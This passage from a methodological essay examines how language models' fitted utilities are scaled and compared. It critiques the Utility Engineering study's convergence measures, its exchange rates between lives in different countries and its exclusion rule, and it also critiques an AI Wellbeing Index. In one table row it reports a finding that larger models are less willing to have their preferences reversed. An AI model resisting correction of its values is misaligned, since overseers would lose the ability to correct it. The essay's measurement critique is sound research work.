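The comparison still depends on the outcome set. The paper recommends setting the variance over all the decisions someone might face, weighted by their initial probabilities, because rescaling separately for each decision can lead to cyclical recommendations. A fixed reference set would be a practical approximation, but someone would still have to choose its contents. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on the research, is less confident. It says that the search for a principled rule failed "in a certain sense", and that any rule which respects unanimous preferences without making one party a dictator can be swayed by irrelevant alternatives and by parties that misreport their preferences.

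### Assuming that models agree about an anchor

A shared anchor makes the gap between one pair of items equal across models, instead of the overall spread. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) does this to compare people who train an AI system by choosing between pairs of items. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability p, the estimate of that teacher's consistency is ln(1/p − 1). Estimates from different teachers are on the same scale if they all compare the same pair. For $10 and the kayak, the formula makes R 2.25 times as consistent as Q (not exactly twice, because it assumes a logistic curve). The method assumes that the teachers have the same utilities and differ only in noise, but researchers comparing two language models often want to find out whether the models' utilities are the same.

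Allison uses a weaker version of the assumption, that one variable has the same underlying effect on promotion for men and women. The ratio of that variable's two coefficients then gives the ratio of the noise, which the researcher can use to rescale the other coefficients. But the choice of this variable, the anchor, can reverse the conclusion. The original coefficients for articles are 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women. With the prestige of the department as the anchor, the women's coefficient becomes 0.040, still about half the men's. With the selectivity of the undergraduate college, it becomes 0.133, almost twice the men's. Selectivity is a fairly ordinary choice, but a poor anchor here because the women's coefficient for it is smaller than its standard error.

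Better measurement wouldn't remove this dependence. Kuha and Mills point out that different minimal sets of assumptions fit the data equally well, yet can give very different estimates. The philosophy paper gives a similar example with two theories about population. Total utilitarianism values the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism values well-being per person. If we assume that they agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every practical decision that affects population size, because its stakes grow with the population. Average utilitarianism dominates if we instead assume that they agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants. Proponents of each theory would favour the assumption that gives it more influence.

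The best argument for shared anchors is that they make the assumption explicit. People can discuss the claim that "P and Q value the gap between $10 and $500,000 equally", and sometimes support it with outside evidence. For instance, if Q is a copy of P with extra training only on asteroid risks, we can reasonably expect it to value money roughly as P does. We have much less reason to expect this of models from different companies. A researcher who assumes that several gaps are equal can also check whether they all imply the same ratio of noise between the two models. Agreement would be some evidence for the assumption, but all the gaps could have changed by the same factor, which would look exactly like a change in noise.

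### Declining to compare magnitudes

Some philosophers reject such comparisons. The philosophy paper cites James Hudson and Edward Gracely as holding that we can never compare values across moral theories, and John Broome as holding that we almost never can. If their view were applied to language models, "Q wants the money more than P does" would have no definite meaning, so no convention could make it true.

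However, people compare the strength of different individuals' preferences all the time. A parent may judge that one child wants the window seat more than the other does, and a government that weighs people's interests against each other has to make similar judgements. Without such comparisons, P and Q might have no basis for a joint decision.

One could reply that comparisons between people draw on much more than their choices. People have similar bodies and show their feelings in similar ways, and we can often imagine ourselves in another person's position. It is less clear which similarities would support comparisons between language models. Overlapping training data might be one, but we can't infer from it that two models' choices are equally noisy. Whoever combines models' preferences into a joint decision can give each model a weight and defend it as a policy, without claiming to have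 measured how strong each model's preferences are.

Comparing trade-offs between models does not require comparing magnitudes. In the choice between the horse and the lottery, P would accept a risk of the asteroid of up to 1/12, or about 8%, and Q and R would accept up to 1/4. These limits are ratios of utility differences within a single model, so they are the same under all four conventions in the table, provided each model follows the expected utility property. When the risk is between 1/12 and 1/4, P would therefore give up a chance at $500,000 to avoid the asteroid, while Q and R would take the risk.

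The trade-offs fit either explanation: P may assign the asteroid a greater disutility than Q does, or it may assign less utility to money. To choose between them, a researcher has to assume that the two models have something in common, such as the same amount of noise, overall spread of utilities, or utility difference between two particular outcomes. The researcher can't tell from the choices alone which of these assumptions is true.

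## Checking which reported results depend on the scale

Many published results don't depend on the choice of origin or unit, so they don't need an assumption about a common unit. A reader can test any statistic by replacing each model's utilities u with g·u + h, using a separate positive g and a separate h for each model, and recalculating it. If the statistic changes, the researcher has to state the origin, the unit or both.

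| Statistic | Depends on origin? | Depends on unit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | No | No | It uses only which of two utilities is higher |
| Rank correlation between models | No | No | It uses only the order of the outcomes |
| Pearson correlation between models | No | No | It centres each model's utilities and divides by their standard deviation |
| Cosine similarity between models | Yes | No | It divides by each vector's length but doesn't centre |
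| Distance between two models' utility vectors | Yes | Yes | It subtracts one model's numbers from the other's |
| Mean absolute error between models | Yes | Yes | It subtracts in the same way |
| Mean absolute error within one fit | No | Yes | The constant h cancels, but g doesn't |
| Share of outcomes above zero | Yes | No | Stretching the scale around zero changes no signs |
| Mean utility | Yes | Yes | It changes to g times the mean, plus h |

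### Invariant statistics still depend on the outcomes

Every statistic in the table also depends on which outcomes or pairs the researcher averages over, whatever the scale. Model P from the previous comparison has utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for $10, the kayak, the horse and $500,000. Suppose another model, W, ranks these four gifts in the opposite order, with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The asteroid has a utility of −9 for both models.

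| Statistic comparing P and W | Four gifts | Asteroid added |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | −1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | 0.89 |

The models rank every pair of gifts in opposite orders, but including the asteroid, which both place far below the gifts, produces a Pearson correlation of 0.89. Rank correlation changes less because it ignores the size of that gap.

Held-out accuracy has the same weakness. A fit that orders the four gifts at random will get half of the six pairs right on average. If it puts the asteroid last, it also gets four easy pairs right, and its expected accuracy over all ten pairs rises to 70%. A paper that reports accuracy or correlation should therefore also report it within topics, and separately for pairs close in utility.

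### Similarity between models

Mazeika and colleagues compare 21 language models in order of their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They find that more capable models have more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence. Their measure is cosine similarity. For two models with utilities u and v, it is:

cosine = Σuv / √(Σu² × Σv²)

Multiplying either model's utilities by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, but adding a constant doesn't. For P and W, which have opposite preferences among the four gifts, the cosine can take almost any value:

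| Origin | Utilities of P | Utilities of W | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four gifts at 0 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | −1 |
| Lowest gift at 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.29 |
| Lowest gift at 10 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11, 10 | 0.98 |

When both models' utilities have a mean of zero, the cosine equals the Pearson correlation, which does not depend on the origin or unit of either scale. Mazeika and colleagues seem to assume zero means. They describe the results of the cosine analysis as correlations, and they say that a later grid of Pearson correlations is "similar to" the grid of cosines. If they centred the utilities, the convergence result holds under any change of origin or unit.

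A rise in correlation with model size could still exaggerate how much the models' preferences converge. Random errors in fitted utilities lower the correlation between models. If such errors make up half the variance of each model's fitted utilities, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.45. Smaller models' choices are harder to predict, so some of the apparent convergence may come from measuring larger models' utilities more accurately. Researchers could check this by fitting each model twice, on separate halves of its answers, and comparing the correlation between models with the correlation between each model's two fits.

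Mazeika and colleagues add a second measure of convergence. They group each model with the four closest to it in MMLU accuracy, calculate the standard deviation of the five models' utilities for each outcome, and average over outcomes. This average falls as MMLU accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.976.

A standard deviation between models needs a stated unit. If the utilities are standardized, it largely repeats the average pairwise correlation. For five models with an average pairwise correlation of r, the variance between models, averaged over outcomes, is 0.8 × (1 − r). Its square root is 0.89 when r = 0, 0.63 when r = 0.5 and 0.28 when r = 0.9. In noise units, the standard deviation would also depend on how decisive the models are. With r = 0.9, it would be 0.28 if each model's utilities had a spread of 1 noise unit, and 0.85 if each had a spread of 3. Because larger models are usually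 more decisive, a fall in the standard deviation as models grow would be more impressive in noise units than in standardized scores.

Mazeika and colleagues do warn that utilities from different models aren't perfectly comparable, but their reason is that each model interprets an outcome in light of its own beliefs about the world. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign a low utility to the news that it has been. They report that this causes little distortion in practice. Standardizing wouldn't correct for differences in belief, because these change the utilities of particular outcomes rather than the whole scale.

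### Errors in expected utility

To test the expected utility property, Mazeika and colleagues measure how far a lottery's fitted utility is from the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Changing the scale multiplies this error by g, while h cancels, as it did in the choices between lotteries. The average error falls as MMLU accuracy rises (correlation −0.874), and they conclude that larger models follow the property more closely. The trend is weaker (−0.676) for lotteries without stated probabilities, such as the result of a future election.

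Changing the unit could reverse this trend. Suppose a small model answers almost at random, so that its fitted utilities are mostly sampling error. If they are standardized and follow a bell curve, its average error on 50–50 lotteries will be about 0.98. Suppose a large model has an average standardized error of 0.3. If the small model's utilities have a spread of 0.3 noise units and the large model's have a spread of 3, their errors in noise units are 0.29 and 0.90. The small model now appears to follow the expected utility property three times as closely, only because its utilities are close together.

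The standardized version is more sensible here, but it still depends on the outcome set. Suppose a lottery gives a 50% chance of $500,000 and a 50% chance of $10, and its fitted utility is 1.2 noise units instead of 1.5. The standardized error is 0.27 for the four-gift set and 0.07 once the asteroid is included. Researchers could instead report the probability of $500,000 that would make the lottery's fitted utility correct. With utilities of 3 for $500,000 and 0 for $10, this is (1.2 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 0.4, compared with the stated 0.5. Neither probability changes with the scale, and a reader can understand both without knowing the rest of the outcome set.

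### Other results in the Utility Engineering study

The same test applies to the study's other main findings:

| Finding | Statistic | What a change of scale can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models are more decisive and have fewer preference cycles | Choice probabilities | Nothing |
| Larger models more often name their highest-utility option in free text | Share of questions | Nothing |
| Larger models are less willing to have their preferences reversed | Correlation | Nothing |
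| Larger models' utilities oppose coercive power | Correlation | Nothing |
| Most models cluster together on a political map | Principal components of the utility vectors | The positions, if models have different origins or units |
| Utilities are stable across languages, wordings and temperatures | Pearson correlation | Nothing, but it can't detect a change of unit |
| Utilities drift little during long coding sessions | Change in fitted utility | The size of the drift |

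The temperature check shows why an invariant statistic isn't always the best one. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between the utilities fitted at different temperatures. Correlations don't depend on the scale of the utilities, so, like the rank comparisons in other temperature studies, they don't show whether the model is equally decisive at every temperature.

Whether the reported drift is small depends on the unit of utility. The researchers fitted utilities for seven outcomes at ten checkpoints in logs of coding work. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted trends had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they describe as minimal drift. If the slopes are per checkpoint, the steepest one amounts to a rise of 0.63 over the whole log. If the utilities are in noise units, an outcome that rose that much would go from winning 50% of comparisons with an unchanged outcome to winning 74%.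 If they are standardized and the standard deviation is 3 noise units, it would go from 50% to 97%. In either case, the comparisons would not reveal an equal rise in all seven utilities.

### Why exchange rates don't depend on the scale

The study's most controversial numbers are exchange rates, such as the claim that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues estimate the utility of N units of each good X, where a good can be lives saved in a country or years of healthy life for a named person. They then fit a curve:

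U_X(N) = a_X·ln N + b_X

The curve implies that each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. To find the quantity M of good Y that is worth as much as N units of X, set the two curves equal and solve:

a_Y·ln M + b_Y = a_X·ln N + b_X

M = exp[(a_X·ln N + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y]

Now replace every utility U with g·U + h. An ordinary least-squares fit to the new utilities has slopes g·a_X and g·a_Y and intercepts g·b_X + h and g·b_Y + h. The exponent becomes:

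[g·a_X·ln N + (g·b_X + h) − (g·b_Y + h)] / (g·a_Y) = (a_X·ln N + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y

The constant h cancels in the subtraction and g cancels in the division, so M is unchanged. Exchange rates are therefore affine-invariant.

For example, suppose N kayaks have a utility of ln N + 1 and N horses have ln N + 2. One horse is then worth e¹ ≈ 2.7 kayaks. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 and adding 50 gives 10·ln N + 60 and 10·ln N + 70, and one horse is still worth e^(10/10) ≈ 2.7 kayaks.

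An exchange rate can nevertheless be hard to interpret, because it depends on the quantity if the slopes differ. Suppose the slope for horses is only 0.5, so that N horses have a utility of 0.5·ln N + 2. One horse is still worth 2.7 kayaks, but 100 horses are worth only 27 kayaks, or 0.27 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate for each pair of goods, but they don't say what quantities it applies to, which anyone quoting the rate needs to know.

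A large exchange rate also doesn't imply a strong preference. With equal slopes of a, a rate of ten to one means that the curves are a·ln 10 apart:

| Slope a, in noise units | Utility difference between one unit of each good | How often the model picks the favoured good, one against one | How often it picks 1,000 units over one of the same good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 99% | Almost always |
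| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 76% |

In the second row, the model hardly responds to the number of lives. Offsetting a slight preference between the groups therefore takes ten times as many lives, so the exchange rate looks alarming even though the model is close to indifferent. Reporting the slope in noise units next to each exchange rate would let readers tell these cases apart.

### The rule that drops badly fitting goods

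The choice of scale can still affect which exchange rates appear in the paper. Mazeika and colleagues leave out any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. Multiplying utilities by g multiplies squared errors by g², so this cut-off has no fixed meaning until the unit is known.

Suppose a curve has a mean squared error of 0.1 in squared noise units. Standardizing over the four gifts divides this by their variance of 1.25, giving 0.08, so the rule drops the good. With the asteroid included, the variance is 18.64 and the error becomes 0.005, so the rule keeps the good. The model's answers about the good are the same in both cases. With the asteroid in the set, a curve could typically be off by almost a full noise unit and still pass.

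Mazeika and colleagues don't say in either version of the paper whether they standardized these utilities. The range of the published utilities suggests that they did, as does the fact that cosines and Pearson correlations appear to be interchangeable. The axis for the expected-utility errors is also consistent with standardization, since it runs up to 1, about the value that random standardized utilities would produce. But these hints don't establish what rule they used, and it is unclear which outcomes would have been standardized together in each exchange-rate experiment.

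The rule has another weakness in any unit. It measures how far the utilities lie from the curve, while the error in an exchange rate depends on that distance divided by the slope. A better measure is exp(e/a), where e is the square root of the mean squared error. It shows by what factor the curve typically misjudges a quantity, and it is affine-invariant because e and a are both multiplied by g. Compare two invented goods:

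| | Steep curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, in noise units | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error, in squared noise units | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Decision in noise units | Drop | Keep |
| Decision after standardizing over four gifts | Drop (0.08) | Keep (0.03) |
| Decision with the asteroid added | Keep (0.005) | Keep (0.002) |
| Typical error in quantity | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 7.4 |

In noise units, the rule drops the good with the more reliable exchange rate and keeps the one whose rate could easily be wrong by a factor of seven. A researcher who doesn't want to change the rule could at least list the excluded goods and report whether the main conclusions hold when they are included.

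### Criticism of what the exchange rates mean

Critics in an online discussion of the study raised a different problem about what the question means. One argued that the claim about trading American for Japanese lives goes far beyond the evidence. Readers will take it to mean that GPT-4o would weight lives this way when advising on a war, comparing charities or running a dangerous workplace. The researchers tested none of these situations. They asked the model which of two short descriptions it preferred and fitted curves to the answers.

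Another critic reran part of the study and suggested that models may treat the options as news. If Option A is that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and Option B is that 500 Muslims are, the prompt omits what happens to the other group. A model might therefore choose the more welcome news without deciding who lives. When the critic rewrote each option to state that the other group dies, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities.

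The first author replied that the prompts deliberately ask about news, because the researchers wanted to measure how good a state of the world each observation implies, relative to what the model already assumes. A prompt stating that the other group dies describes a different state of the world, so he wouldn't expect identical utilities. He added that a version specifying that the people "would otherwise die" gave similar results. He also said that terminal illness exists everywhere, so learning that someone has it reveals little about a country, and that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

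The critics' objections aren't about scale, so the invariance proof doesn't rebut them. A change of origin or unit can't alter an exchange rate, and neither can a prompt that only makes every answer noisier by the same factor. If the rewritten prompt really moved the rates towards 1, it must have changed the relative utilities, or changed the noise of some outcomes more than others.

The reply defends the method reasonably well, but the headline less well. Saying that a model is "willing to trade off" lives suggests a decision with victims on both sides, whereas the researchers set out to measure reactions to news. A safer claim is that GPT-4o, when it answers this question without reasoning first, is indifferent at about ten American lives to one Japanese life. How far this predicts its decisions elsewhere needs to be tested, and the apparent sensitivity to wording and reasoning is a good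 reason to expect different ratios.

### The AI Wellbeing Index

The Center for AI Safety ranks eight models on the same evaluation set by an AI Wellbeing Index, the fraction of interactions in which a model doesn't have a "confidently negative" experience. The project site gives neither a formula nor the cut-off for "confidently", and its chart uses the simpler label "share of non-negative experiences". According to the site's guide to the paper, the section on what AIs like and dislike introduces the index, so the exact rule is most likely to be there.

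All plausible versions depend on the zero point, and some also depend on the unit or the noise. The next table shows how much this matters, treating each of the 18 published category values as one interaction. The last three rules count an experience as confidently negative if a draw from its Thurstonian distribution has at least a 90% chance of falling below zero.

| An experience counts against the index if it is | Published zero point | Zero point 0.2 higher | Zero point 0.2 lower |
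|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 44% | 39% | 56% |
| More than 0.5 below zero | 72% | 61% | 72% |
| Confidently negative, σ = 0.5 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Confidently negative, σ = 1 | 83% | 72% | 94% |
| Confidently negative, σ = 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the unit wouldn't change the first row. It would lower the published-zero value in the second row from 72% to 56%, because a fixed margin of 0.5 would then exclude fewer experiences. The last three rows wouldn't change, since σ would double too.

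The more serious problem in these three rows is that a noisier model gets a higher score even when its average utilities are identical, because it is harder to be confident that any experience is negative. At σ = 2, the model appears never to have a clearly bad experience. The Center for AI Safety reports that larger models are consistently less happy than smaller ones from the same company. If the index uses a rule like this, the larger models may score lower simply because they answer more consistently. Publishing the plain share of experiences below zero would help test this explanation, since that share doesn't depend directly on σ.

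The index also depends on the mix of interactions. Suppose one model dislikes only jailbreak attempts and another dislikes only tedious tasks. If the set contains 10% jailbreaks and 30% tedious tasks, the first model scores 90% and the second 70%. Swapping the two shares reverses the ranking. A fixed evaluation set gives both models the same mix, but that mix may not be representative of what users ask. Reporting scores by category would let readers apply their own weights.

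### What a paper should report

A paper can make its utilities much easier to check by including the following:

1. The raw choice counts for every pair, separately for each order of the options, along with the number of unusable replies. These let other researchers refit the utilities under any convention and find outcomes that always win or lose.
2. The noise convention. This includes the formula, the assumed variance, the temperature, and any penalty or stopping rule.
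3. The complete outcome list, with the exact wording and the fitted mean and variance of each outcome. If the utilities are standardized, the paper should also give the mean and standard deviation before standardizing, in noise units.
4. The anchors and their standard errors. If there is a zero point, the paper should say how the researchers found it and how far it could move without changing the main signs.
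5. The main results under a second normalization. A study that standardizes could repeat its analysis in noise units or with a frozen reference set.

The fifth item requires no new questions to the model and is most useful for trends across models, such as the trend in expected-utility errors. If a trend reverses when measured in noise units, the paper should show both versions and give reasons for preferring one unit for the question at hand.
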